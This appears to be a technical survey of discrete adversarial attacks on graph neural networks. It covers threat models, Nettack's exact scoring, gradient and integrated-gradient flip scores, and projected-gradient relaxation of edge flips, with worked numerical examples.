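# Discrete adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: differentiable relaxations of edge and attribute edits, compared with attacks on categorical tables

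## Graph classifiers, discrete edits and the attacker's problem

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data structured as a network. It computes a representation of each node from the attributes of that node and its neighbours, then uses it to make a prediction, most often of the node's class. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the model predict wrongly. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of credit scoring, where a fraudster can fake links to several high-credit customers to evade the model meant to detect fraud.

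Graph data is mostly discrete. Two accounts are either linked or not, and a document either contains a word or doesn't. An attacker limited to a few edits must therefore choose one set of edits from an enormous number of possible sets. Most known attacks use gradients to choose, but gradients are meant for quantities that vary smoothly, and this mismatch causes most of the difficulty in the field.

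### Node classification and the GCN

The usual test case is a citation graph. Each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and each node's class is the paper's topic. The model receives the topics of a few papers and predicts the rest.

The input consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each of the $N$ nodes, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The attribute matrix $X$ has a row for each node and a column for each attribute. In a citation graph the attributes are usually words, so a 1 in $X$ means that a particular paper contains a particular word. Citations have a direction, but most experiments treat them as undirected edges, which makes $A$ symmetric.

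The standard victim in these experiments is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}=X$. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights. $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from each node to itself, so that each node's update includes its own representation as well as its neighbours'. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees in $\tilde A$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero.

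The degree normalisation is the part that matters for attacks, because flipping one edge also changes the weights of other edges at its endpoints, even within a single layer. Node $j$ contributes to its neighbour $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of $i$ including the self-loop. Suppose a paper has three neighbours, so $\tilde d_i=4$, and one of them also has $\tilde d_j=4$. The weight between them is $1/4$. If an attacker gives the first paper a fourth neighbour, that weight drops to $1/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.224$, about 11% lower, although the attacker did not change the edge between the two.

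Kipf and Welling stack two layers and turn the output into class probabilities, so each prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. This is useful because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic, a tendency known as homophily. But it also lets an attacker change a node's prediction without changing that node's own attributes or edges, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*.

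### Training with the test nodes in view

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss (the negative log of the probability given to the correct class) on the labelled nodes. On the citation graph Cora, Kipf and Welling used 20 labels for each of seven topics, so 140 of the 2,708 papers were labelled. Training also used the words and citations of the other papers, but not their labels, which makes this transductive learning. In inductive learning, the test nodes are added only after training.

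In the transductive setting, it is hard to define an attack on a trained model. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that attacks on a fixed model are unrealistic in this setting because the test nodes are part of the training data, so tampering with them before training also alters the training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, pointed out that if the defender has already seen the clean graph and only the attacker changes it later, the defender can store the clean graph and use it in place of whatever arrives at test time. This defence is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy, but it is useless as a model. Gosch and colleagues showed that this also matters in practice. A flexible GNN that they trained on attacked graphs came close to this trivial solution by memorising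 predictions made on the clean graph. They moved to the inductive setting, as did Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*.

Many results on test-time attacks nonetheless come from transductive benchmarks. These results are best read as measurements of how sensitive a trained model is to edits of its input. They are weaker evidence about whether an attack would work against a defender who kept a copy of the old graph.

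### Threat models

A threat model states when the attacker acts, what he wants and what he knows. An evasion attack changes the input of a model whose weights are already fixed. A poisoning attack changes the data first, and the victim then trains on the result. Jin and colleagues write both as one problem, in which the attacker looks for a perturbed graph $\hat G$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

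Here $f_\theta$ is the GNN with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is a loss that decreases as the victim makes more errors. Setting $G'$ to the clean graph gives evasion, and setting $G'=\hat G$ gives poisoning. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate edit also changes the victim's trained weights, which makes it a bilevel problem (one optimisation nested in another).

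Recent evidence suggests that retraining often doesn't repair the damage. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments, scoring each perturbed graph on both the original model and a retrained one. With a budget of one edit per target node, the attack Nettack, which picks its edits greedily, made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets on the citation graph Cora before retraining and 33.5% after. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the rate rose from 28.1% to 36.4%. These figures show no sign of recovery, though part of the rise may be noise, because the targets were nodes that the *original* model had classified correctly, and a retrained model will misclassify a few of those even without an attack.

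Attackers also have different goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get one node or a small set of nodes misclassified. In a global (or untargeted) attack, he tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph, with one budget shared by all the nodes. A targeted attack can be a direct attack, which edits the target itself, or an influencer attack, which edits only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts to change the classification of one he doesn't control.

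The choice of targets can make an attack look better than it is. Zügner and colleagues picked the ten nodes that the model classified with the widest margin (the score of the true class minus the highest score of any wrong class), the ten with the narrowest, and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues objected that such a sample underrepresents nodes with many neighbours, which are usually harder to attack, and added a quota of high-degree and low-degree nodes.

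Attackers are conventionally classified into three types by what they know. As Jin and colleagues define them, a white-box attacker has the victim model's weights, the training data and the labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training labels, and so can train a substitute classifier and attack that instead. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the labels, but can see the graph and query the victim model for its outputs.

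Papers do not use these labels consistently. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) describes attacks through a classifier the attacker trained as "transfer-based black-box", while Jin and colleagues classify the same kind of attack as gray-box. It is safer to check what the attacker had access to than to rely on the label.

A real fraudster is unlikely to have the victim model's weights. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, defend the white-box setting because it is the most powerful threat model, so it shows how a model behaves under worst-case noise and whether a defence holds up. White-box evasion is also the simplest setting for studying the discrete problem, because the attacker only has to work out which edits to make.

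### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" turns up constantly in this literature and has at least two meanings that are easy to confuse.

A *surrogate model* is a classifier that the attacker trains in place of a victim model they can't inspect. Zügner and colleagues used a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity, which simplifies to $\text{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ is a single weight matrix. They chose edits that worsened this model's predictions, then tested whether the same edits worsened the predictions of other models trained on the altered graph.

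A *differentiable surrogate*, or relaxation, replaces the discrete problem with a continuous one. An edge can only be present or absent, but the attacker temporarily lets it take a value in between, such as 0.3, to use gradients.

Using a surrogate model and using a relaxation are independent choices. A white-box attacker with the victim's own weights needs no surrogate model but may well use a relaxation. Nettack uses a surrogate model but no relaxation, because it scores each candidate edge by the loss after a whole flip. When an attack fails, the edits may be weak because the surrogate model resembles the victim poorly or because the relaxation gave a poor estimate of the flips' effect, and these faults have different remedies.

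Geisler and colleagues add a further use, the *surrogate loss*. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so attackers optimize a smoother function instead, such as cross-entropy. But in a global attack with a small budget, cross-entropy can keep rising while accuracy doesn't change, because the attack uses its edits on nodes that are already misclassified.

### The problem in symbols

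Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, supplied a convenient notation for edge edits. An undirected graph with $N$ nodes has $n=N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes. Give each pair a variable that equals 1 if the attacker flips it and 0 if he leaves it alone, and collect these in a vector $s\in\{0,1\}^n$. Let $S$ be the same information laid out as a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix. The attacked graph is then

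$$A'=A+C\circ S,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The matrix $C$ marks what a flip would do: $+1$ for a pair with no edge, which the attacker can only add, and $-1$ for a pair with an edge, which he can only remove. Its diagonal is zero.

In a graph with three nodes and a single edge, between nodes 1 and 2, $C_{12}=-1$ and $C_{13}=C_{23}=+1$. Flipping the pairs (1,2) and (2,3) removes this edge and adds one between nodes 2 and 3, which counts as two flips.

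With a budget of $\Delta$ flips and fixed weights $\theta$, the evasion attacker solves

$$\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(A+C\circ S,\,X),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf 1^\top s\le\Delta,$$

where $y$ holds the labels and $\mathbf 1^\top s$ simply counts the ones in $s$. Xu and colleagues minimise the negative of such a loss, which comes to the same thing. Attribute attacks have the same form with bits of $X$ in place of pairs of nodes, and Zügner and colleagues let both kinds of edit draw on one budget.

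Cora-ML, a relative of Cora that many attack papers use, shows how large the attacker's search space is. Zügner and Günnemann list 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges, 2,879 attributes and seven classes for it. Those counts give $2{,}810\times 2{,}809/2=3{,}946{,}645$ node pairs to choose from. A budget of 5% of the edges, a common choice, allows 399 flips, and there are roughly $10^{1766}$ ways to choose which 399 pairs to flip.

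Even a small edit budget can leave too many combinations to search exhaustively. At a thousand model evaluations per second (an assumed speed), trying every single flip would take a little over an hour, and trying every pair of flips would take nearly 250 years. A direct attack on one node has only 2,809 candidate node pairs, but there are still about $1.5\times10^{15}$ ways to choose five of them to flip. Geisler and colleagues note that problems of this type are often NP-complete, so an efficient general method for finding the exact optimum is unlikely.

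Edge budgets are not always directly comparable between papers. Gosch and colleagues give 5% of Cora-ML's edges as 798 changes, twice the figure above, apparently because each undirected edge fills two entries of $A$. But even 399 flips, with no further limits, let an attacker rewire many neighbourhoods completely, since the average node on Cora-ML has 5.68 neighbours. As Gosch and colleagues argue, it is hard to call that a small perturbation, so they also cap the changes at each node. Zügner and colleagues instead require the attack to leave the graph's degree distribution almost unchanged.

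### Why small steps don't work

Attacks on image classifiers avoid this kind of search. A pixel's brightness is close to continuous, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and change each one slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The result is still an image, and people don't notice the changes if they are small.

Applying the same method to $A$ gives a matrix with entries like 0.02 and 0.97, which does not describe a citation graph. Rounding each entry to the nearest whole number undoes the attack by restoring the original graph. Zügner and Günnemann also object that the matrix would be dense, with millions of nonzero entries, while the real graph has a few thousand edges.

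The gradient is easy to compute because the GCN formula accepts fractional edge weights, so one can differentiate it with respect to any entry of $A$, including the zeros. But the derivative describes an infinitesimal change, while a flip changes the entry by a full unit. Consider two unconnected nodes with $\tilde d_i=4$ and $\tilde d_j=2$. An edge of weight $t$ between them would have the normalised weight $t/\sqrt{(4+t)(2+t)}$. The slope at $t=0$ is $1/\sqrt 8\approx0.354$, and the true value at $t=1$ is $1/\sqrt{15}\approx0.258$. Extrapolating from the gradient therefore overstates the new edge's weight by 37%. This comparison leaves out the flip's effect on the other edges at both nodes and the interactions between several flips.

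Attackers have responded in two main ways. The first uses the gradient to rank flips. The attacker computes it for every pair, makes the single flip that looks most harmful, recomputes on the altered graph, and repeats until the budget runs out. The graph stays discrete throughout, and the gradient only has to rank a good flip near the top. The second relaxes all the flips together. Xu and colleagues let every entry of $s$ take any value between 0 and 1 and optimize the whole vector by projected gradient descent, which brings the vector back within the budget after each step. They round it to a set of whole flips only at the end.

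## Using a gradient to choose one edit at a time

Nettack, the best-known greedy attack, chooses edges by computing the exact loss after each whole flip instead of using a gradient. Zügner and colleagues could do this because Nettack's surrogate model is linear. The exact losses make Nettack a useful benchmark for the gradient methods.

### Nettack's exact scores

The surrogate gives each node the class scores in the matching row of $\hat A^2XW$. Nettack's loss for a target node $v_0$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the current class $c_{\text{old}}$:

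$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat A^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}.$$

Once the difference between the two scores rises above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target. The softmax does not affect this difference because, on a log scale, it subtracts the same amount from both scores.

While the attacker edits only edges, $XW$ stays fixed, so he only needs to know how the target's row of $\hat A^2$ changes. Writing $\tilde a_{ij}$ for the entries of $\tilde A$, each entry of that row is

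$$[\hat A^2]_{v_0v}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_{v_0}\tilde d_v}}\sum_k\frac{\tilde a_{v_0k}\,\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}.$$

The sum runs over the two-step routes from $v_0$ to $v$. Flipping the pair $(m,n)$ adds or removes the edge between $m$ and $n$ and changes both nodes' degrees, so only the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ can change. The program replaces these terms and rescales by the new degrees, which takes the same time however large the graph is. Most entries in the row are zero because only nodes in the target's two-step neighbourhood can have nonzero entries.

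Nettack scores every permitted flip this way, makes the best one, and repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. The same loop also considers attribute flips and skips edge flips that would break the limit on the degree distribution.

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues allowed each target a number of flips equal to its degree plus two, and retrained the victim model after the attack. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%, whereas adding random edges to nodes of other classes left 61% correct. The share fell from 88% to 2% on Citeseer, and from 93% to 6% on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. The budget was generous, since a paper with three neighbours could lose all of them and gain two unrelated ones.

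They also adapted the fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers that follows the sign of the gradient, to make whole flips. After the attack, 3% of targets were still classified correctly on Cora-ML and 7% on Citeseer, close to Nettack's results, but 41% on PolBlogs. When they plotted the gradient against the true change in loss for individual flips, the two often did not match and sometimes had opposite signs.

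Nettack's scores are exact only for the linear surrogate. They are still estimates of what happens to the real, nonlinear GCN.

### The gradient score and the Fast Gradient Attack

Nonlinear models have no such shortcut, and trying every flip separately is slow. Using a gradient is much faster, since a single backward pass through the GCN gives the derivative of the loss for every node pair.

Let $g_{uv}=\partial\mathcal L/\partial A_{uv}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. The score of a flip is

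$$S(u,v)=g_{uv}\,(1-2a_{uv}).$$

The bracket is the entry $C_{uv}$ from the earlier notation, $+1$ for an absent edge and $-1$ for a present one. It corrects the sign, because the gradient describes the effect of increasing $A_{uv}$, while removing an existing edge decreases it. Suppose $g_{uv}=0.3$. If the two nodes have no edge, adding one should raise the loss by about 0.3. If they already have one, removing it should lower the loss by about 0.3, so the score is $-0.3$ and the attacker keeps the edge.

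Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, used this score to attack a single target. They train a GCN on the clean graph and differentiate the target's cross-entropy loss with respect to $A$. They average the two derivatives for each undirected edge and set the diagonal to zero to rule out self-loops. They then discard pairs where the gradient's sign would require adding an edge that already exists or removing one that doesn't, flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient, and recompute the gradient.

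Chen and colleagues report that the Fast Gradient Attack has higher success rates than Nettack and modifies fewer links, whereas Zügner and colleagues had found their own gradient baseline weaker than Nettack. Both results could be right, because Nettack computes exact scores on a simplified model while the Fast Gradient Attack computes approximate scores on the GCN itself, and either error could be larger on a given graph. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested Nettack and a gradient-sign attack on 40 targets per graph. On both Cora-ML and Citeseer, each attack left only one target correctly classified, so the test could hardly have shown which attack was stronger.

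### A flip the gradient gets wrong

A toy model shows how the gradient can favour the wrong edit. Suppose a node's score is the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The target has value 0 and a single neighbour, with value 2, so its score is 1. To lower the score, the attacker can either delete the neighbour or insert an edge to a node with value $-1$.

The gradient predicts a change of $-0.5$ for the deletion and $-1$ for the insertion, so the attacker chooses the insertion. But the insertion gives $(0+2-1)/3=1/3$, a true change of about $-0.67$. Deleting the neighbour would have had a larger effect, a change of $-1$, because it leaves only the target's own value of 0.

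The same error occurs at any size. Let the average be $m$ and let it cover $W$ values, including the target's own. The derivative with respect to the weight of a node with value $x$ is $(x-m)/W$, whether or not that node is already a neighbour. The true changes are

$$\text{insertion: }\ \frac{x-m}{W+1},\qquad\text{deletion: }\ -\frac{x-m}{W-1}.$$

An insertion adds a term to the average, which dilutes its effect, and a deletion has the opposite result. The gradient does not account for this change in the number of terms, so it overstates insertions by a factor of $(W+1)/W$ and understates deletions by a factor of $(W-1)/W$. Together, these errors favour insertion by a factor of $(W+1)/(W-1)$, which is 3 in the toy example, about 1.35 for a node with Cora-ML's average of 5.68 neighbours, and 1.05 for a node with 40 neighbours. The attacker makes a wrong choice only if the inserted value is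 further from $m$ than the deleted one, but by less than this factor.

None of these factors carries over exactly to a GCN, because a GCN has degree normalisation, a second layer and a nonlinearity. The toy model still shows that averaging alone can produce an insertion bias.

Recomputing the gradient after each flip corrects some of these errors. Suppose the attacker has two flips and can connect two new nodes, each with value $-1$. The original gradient ranks both insertions above the deletion, and making both lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the attacker recomputes the gradient after the first insertion, the predicted changes are $-0.56$ for the deletion and $-0.44$ for the second insertion. Deleting the neighbour then lowers the score to $-0.5$, the lowest possible with two flips.

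Flipping several edges after each gradient computation is a common way to save time, but it calls for caution because the gradient is stale after the first flip. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this method in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*. They also attack only nodes that look easy to mislead, those with few neighbours and a narrow margin, and shortlist the nodes to connect them to. They report better results than earlier global attacks, so a good choice of targets can evidently outweigh some staleness in the gradient.

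Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that scoring each flip separately, even perfectly, ignores interactions between edges. In the toy example, the deletion and one insertion change the score by $-1$ and $-0.67$ separately, a total of $-1.67$, but by only $-1.5$ together. Nettack's exact scoring has the same limitation, because it also selects one flip before evaluating the next.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, used the Fast Gradient Attack to distort a GNN's confidence while leaving its predicted classes unchanged. Often, flipping the edge that lowered confidence the most also changed the class, which ended the attack early. They re-ranked the candidate edges by whether flipping them was likely to preserve the class, and replaced the greedy loop with beam search, which keeps several partial sets of edits instead of one.

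### Following an edge from absent to present

If the trouble is that the gradient describes only the start of a flip, an obvious remedy is to measure it along the way. Wu and colleagues did this with integrated gradients, a technique for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. It compares the input with a baseline and adds up the gradients at points between the two. For an adjacency matrix $A$, a baseline matrix $B$ and a model output $F$, the score of a node pair is

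$$\text{IG}_{ij}=(A_{ij}-B_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(B+\alpha(A-B)\big)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{A_{ij}-B_{ij}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(B+\tfrac km(A-B)\big)}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

Wu and colleagues score deletions using a baseline of all zeros, the graph with no edges. They score insertions using a baseline of all ones, the graph with every possible edge, and reverse the sign so that the score refers to adding the edge. They use the same idea for node attributes.

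Their motivating example is the function that returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its gradient at 0 is taken to be 0, yet the function rises by 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Gradients taken at points between 0 and 1 would reveal the rise.

The integral is less exact than it looks, however, because all the entries of the matrix move together along the path. If only $A_{ij}$ moved, the integral would equal the true change in $F$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Between the all-ones matrix and the real graph, the target has fractional edges to every other node. The score of a missing edge is therefore an average over graphs very different from the one under attack.

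Wu and colleagues checked their scores by brute force on an example target and found a close match with 20 steps along the path. They removed nodes and edges one at a time, so the check provides little evidence about the scores for insertions, which they observed that attackers prefer.

Integrated gradients improved the attack. The fairest comparison is with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which ranks edits by the ordinary gradient of the model's output. Out of 100 random targets on each graph, switching from ordinary to integrated gradients reduced the number still correctly classified from 4 to 0 on Cora, from 6 to 1 on Citeseer and from 4 to 1 on PolBlogs. These differences are small because the ordinary attack already succeeded on at least 94% of the targets. In a separate test on 40 targets from Cora-ML, the average margin also fell modestly, from $-0.828$ to $-0.897$ (lower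 is better for the attacker).

Twenty steps require twenty gradient computations for each baseline. Wu and colleagues then rank the edits once and work down the list, whereas the older Fast Gradient Attack computes a new gradient for each flip. For a target with a budget of five flips, the Fast Gradient Attack therefore needs fewer gradient computations. The all-ones baseline also loses the graph's sparsity, since all of the about 7.9 million entries in the Cora-ML matrix are nonzero along most of the path.

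Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, object that integrated gradients take so much computation that they are limited to evasion attacks on small graphs. This claim is too general, because Wu and colleagues retrained their victim models after the edits. But the computation is a serious problem in the kind of attack that Liu and colleagues study, where the attacker retrains a surrogate model after every flip and would need to calculate all those gradients again each time.

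They vary a single edge and hold the rest of the graph fixed. To limit computation, they first use the ordinary gradient to shortlist 64 candidates. They then set each candidate edge to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and average the five gradients. In the toy example above, this gives about $-0.86$ for the deletion and $-0.61$ for the insertion. These values are slightly off, but the deletion now correctly ranks first.

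For a single edge, though, the exact change in loss can be computed without gradients, by subtracting the loss on the graph without the edge from the loss on the graph with it. Sampling's only possible advantage is therefore speed. Liu and colleagues process 16 candidates at once, so 64 candidates take 20 gradient computations, compared with 65 loss evaluations for the exact differences. Their ablations do not include the exact version, so it's unclear whether the approximation weakens the attack.

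When they plotted the gradient for each of four example edges over the whole interval, the starting value overstated the average for three edges and understated it for the fourth. So the error occurs in trained GNNs, but not always in the same direction.

### Noise in the gradient itself

Liu and colleagues identify two further errors, which have nothing to do with the size of a flip.

A surrogate's gradients depend on the random weights it starts training from. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradient of two edges, which averaged about 0.007 for one and 0.004 for the other. Flipping the first edge did more harm, but the distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trains only one surrogate may rank the two in the wrong order. Averaging over many surrogates would help but takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues instead add 0.8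 times the accumulated gradient from earlier rounds to the current one. This assumes that one flip barely changes the graph, so that old gradients remain relevant. After many rounds, the current gradient has only a fifth of the total weight. Outdated gradients do limited damage, because the sum only selects a shortlist of edits, which the attack then rescores on the current graph.

The other error comes from the node attributes. On Citeseer, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, too small to matter for classification, made the gradient of an example edge fluctuate. The attack therefore averages the gradient over five noisy copies of the attributes.

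With a budget of 5% of the edges, the combined attack reduced the accuracy of a retrained GCN to 73.7% on Cora and 71.5% on PolBlogs. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison, which uses a meta-gradient (a gradient taken through the training itself), reduced it to 75.8% on both datasets. The combined attack's gain was under one percentage point on Citeseer, and against GraphSAGE on PolBlogs, the combined attack did slightly worse than the meta-gradient attack.

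This table gives the GCN's accuracy after the attack in each ablation, so a higher number means the missing correction mattered more.

| | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 73.7% | 74.0% | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Without sampling along the flip | 74.6% | 75.3% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Without gradients from earlier rounds | 75.2% | 74.7% | 60.3% | 71.8% |
| Without noisy copies | 74.5% | 75.1% | 60.0% | 72.0% |

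Sampling along the flip improves the result by only about one percentage point, a small gain for fixing what looks like the method's most basic flaw. This is probably because a greedy attacker doesn't need accurate scores, only a harmful flip near the top of the list, and the shortlist already contains 64 good candidates. The correction for random training also wouldn't matter to a white-box attacker with fixed weights, who has the victim's own gradient and no training randomness to average over.

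### Why attackers add edges between classes

The insertion bias of the gradient can't be the only reason attackers prefer to add edges. Wu and colleagues observed the preference in every attack they tried, including Nettack, whose edge scores have no such bias. The large number of possible additions probably contributes. An average node in Cora-ML has fewer than six neighbours and about 2,800 other nodes it could be connected to, so the most harmful edit is likely to be an addition.

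Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, offer a more specific explanation. They replace the GNN with label propagation, a simple rule that predicts a node's class from the classes of its neighbours. If $n_1$ neighbours belong to the target's class and $n_2$ to another, the confidence in the correct class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. The attacker can add an edge of small weight $\delta$ to the other class, or weaken an edge to the target's own class by $\delta$. The confidence after the addition minus the confidence after the weakening is

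$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta}-\frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}=\frac{\delta\,(n_2-n_1+\delta)}{(n_1+n_2)^2-\delta^2}.$$

If $n_1>n_2$ and $\delta$ is tiny, this is negative, so adding an edge between classes does more harm.

The assumption that $\delta$ is tiny does not matter much. With a whole flip, $\delta=1$, the two edits lower the confidence equally if the correct class leads by one neighbour, and the insertion lowers it more if the lead is larger. For example, with three neighbours against one, the insertion lowers the confidence from 75% to 60% and the deletion only to 67%.

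The assumption that $n_1>n_2$ matters more. With several classes, a class can have the most neighbours without having more than half of them. Suppose four of a node's ten neighbours share its class, and the other six are split evenly between two classes. An insertion lowers the confidence to $4/11$, or 36%, and a deletion lowers it to $3/9$, or 33%, so deletion is stronger by this measure. Deletion also becomes stronger once an attack has given a node more neighbours from other classes than from its own.

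Real attacks on citation graphs behave roughly as the argument predicts. With a 5% budget, Liu and colleagues' attack reduced the share of Cora's edges that join papers of the same class from 74.4% to 70.2%. Deletions alone could not have brought it below about 73%. But a large drop in this share is not essential to a successful attack. When they penalised the drop, the share fell only to 72.7%, yet the attack still cut a GCN's accuracy from 81.7% to 72.9%. Without the penalty, accuracy fell to 68.7%, so the penalised attack still did about two thirds of the damage.

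Label propagation also ignores node attributes, which may be closer to what the attacker exploits. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) shows that, for a linearised GCN, the attack loss changes most when the attacker connects nodes whose aggregated attributes are dissimilar. The derivation measures similarity with the matrix $K=A^\tau X(A^\tau X)^\top$, where $\tau$ is the number of layers, and does not use the nodes' classes. On a citation graph, the class-based and attribute-based accounts mostly agree, because papers on different topics use different words.

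Wu and colleagues found supporting evidence by testing a simple defence. Before training, they deleted every edge between papers with no words in common. After a Nettack attack on Cora-ML, this raised the share of correctly classified targets from 2.5% to 60%, so the attack had evidently relied on such edges. Accuracy on the clean graph hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues concluded that averaging in a GCN surrogate blurs the differences the attacker is looking for, because it makes neighbouring nodes look more alike. Their proof covers only a large number of averaging rounds, and a standard GCN has two. But their remedy, a surrogate that passes the raw attributes along beside the averaged ones, worked well on some graphs. It reduced the victim GCN's accuracy to 68.2% on Cora-ML, compared with 75.0% under GraD, an earlier attack with the same form of loss. The corresponding figures were 68.7%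 and 71.4% on Cora, but 55.7% and 55.8% on Citeseer. On Cora-ML, at least, improving the surrogate reduced accuracy by far more than the one point or so from sampling along the flip.

All of this evidence comes from graphs in which neighbours tend to share a class. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) proves that on graphs where neighbours tend to differ in class, the best direction of attack depends on the degrees of the two nodes. Making the neighbourhood more mixed still works if either node has few neighbours, but if both have many, the effective attack makes neighbours more alike.

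## Relaxing all edge flips together

A greedy attacker rarely undoes a flip, even when later flips make it redundant. In 2019, Xu and colleagues avoided this by optimizing all possible flips together with projected gradient descent (PGD) and rounding only at the end.

### The relaxed problem

In the discrete problem, the attacker picks a vector $s\in\{0,1\}^n$ with at most $\Delta$ ones. The relaxed attacker picks from the larger set

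$$\mathcal S=\{s\in[0,1]^n:\ \mathbf 1^\top s\le\Delta\}.$$

The attacked graph is still $A+C\circ S$, but its edges can now have fractional weights. A value of 0.3 on an absent edge creates an edge of weight 0.3, and the same value on an existing edge lowers its weight to 0.7. The budget now limits the sum of the values instead of the number of flips, so a budget of 1 allows one whole flip or ten flips of 0.1 each. On Cora, which has 2,708 papers, the attacker optimizes 3,665,278 values.

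When $\Delta$ is a whole number, the corners of $\mathcal S$ are exactly the sets of whole flips that the budget allows. If the loss were a linear function of $s$, it would reach its maximum at a corner, and the attacker would lose nothing by relaxing the problem. Only the set is convex in what Xu and colleagues call a convex relaxation. The loss of a GNN is a complicated nonlinear function of $s$, so the best fractional solution may not be at a corner, and gradient steps may not find it.

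Xu and colleagues tried two losses. Let $Z_{i,c}$ be the probability that the GNN gives to class $c$ for node $i$, and let $y_i$ be the node's label. Written so that the attacker wants to raise them, the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_i\log Z_{i,y_i},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{CW}}=\sum_i\min\Big\{\max_{c\ne y_i}Z_{i,c}-Z_{i,y_i},\ \kappa\Big\}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy. $\mathcal L_{\text{CW}}$ adapts a loss that Carlini and Wagner designed for attacks on image classifiers. It measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the right one. Unlike cross-entropy, it is capped at a lead of $\kappa\ge0$, and a node past that lead contributes no gradient.

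Both losses need labels, and an attacker would not normally know the test nodes' labels. Xu and colleagues used the predictions of a separately trained model in their place.

Each step moves $s$ along the gradient and then projects it back into $\mathcal S$:

$$s^{(t)}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big[s^{(t-1)}+\eta_t\nabla\mathcal L(s^{(t-1)})\big].$$

They ran 200 steps with a step size of $\eta_t=200/\sqrt t$, so that later steps are smaller.

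### Projecting back into the budget

After a gradient step, some values may lie outside the interval from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed the budget. The projection replaces the resulting vector $a$ with the closest point of $\mathcal S$. Xu and colleagues derived a simple formula for it:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal S}(a)=\text{clip}(a-\mu\mathbf 1).$$

Here "clip" raises negative entries to 0 and lowers entries above 1 to 1. If clipping alone brings the sum within the budget, $\mu=0$. Otherwise $\mu$ is the positive number that makes the clipped entries add up to exactly $\Delta$. The same $\mu$ is subtracted from every entry because all pairs count equally toward the budget.

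Suppose the vector is $(0.9, 0.7, 0.2)$ and the budget is 1. The entries add up to 1.8, which is over the budget. Subtracting $\mu=0.3$ from each entry gives $(0.6, 0.4, -0.1)$, and clipping the negative entry to 0 gives $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, which adds up to 1.

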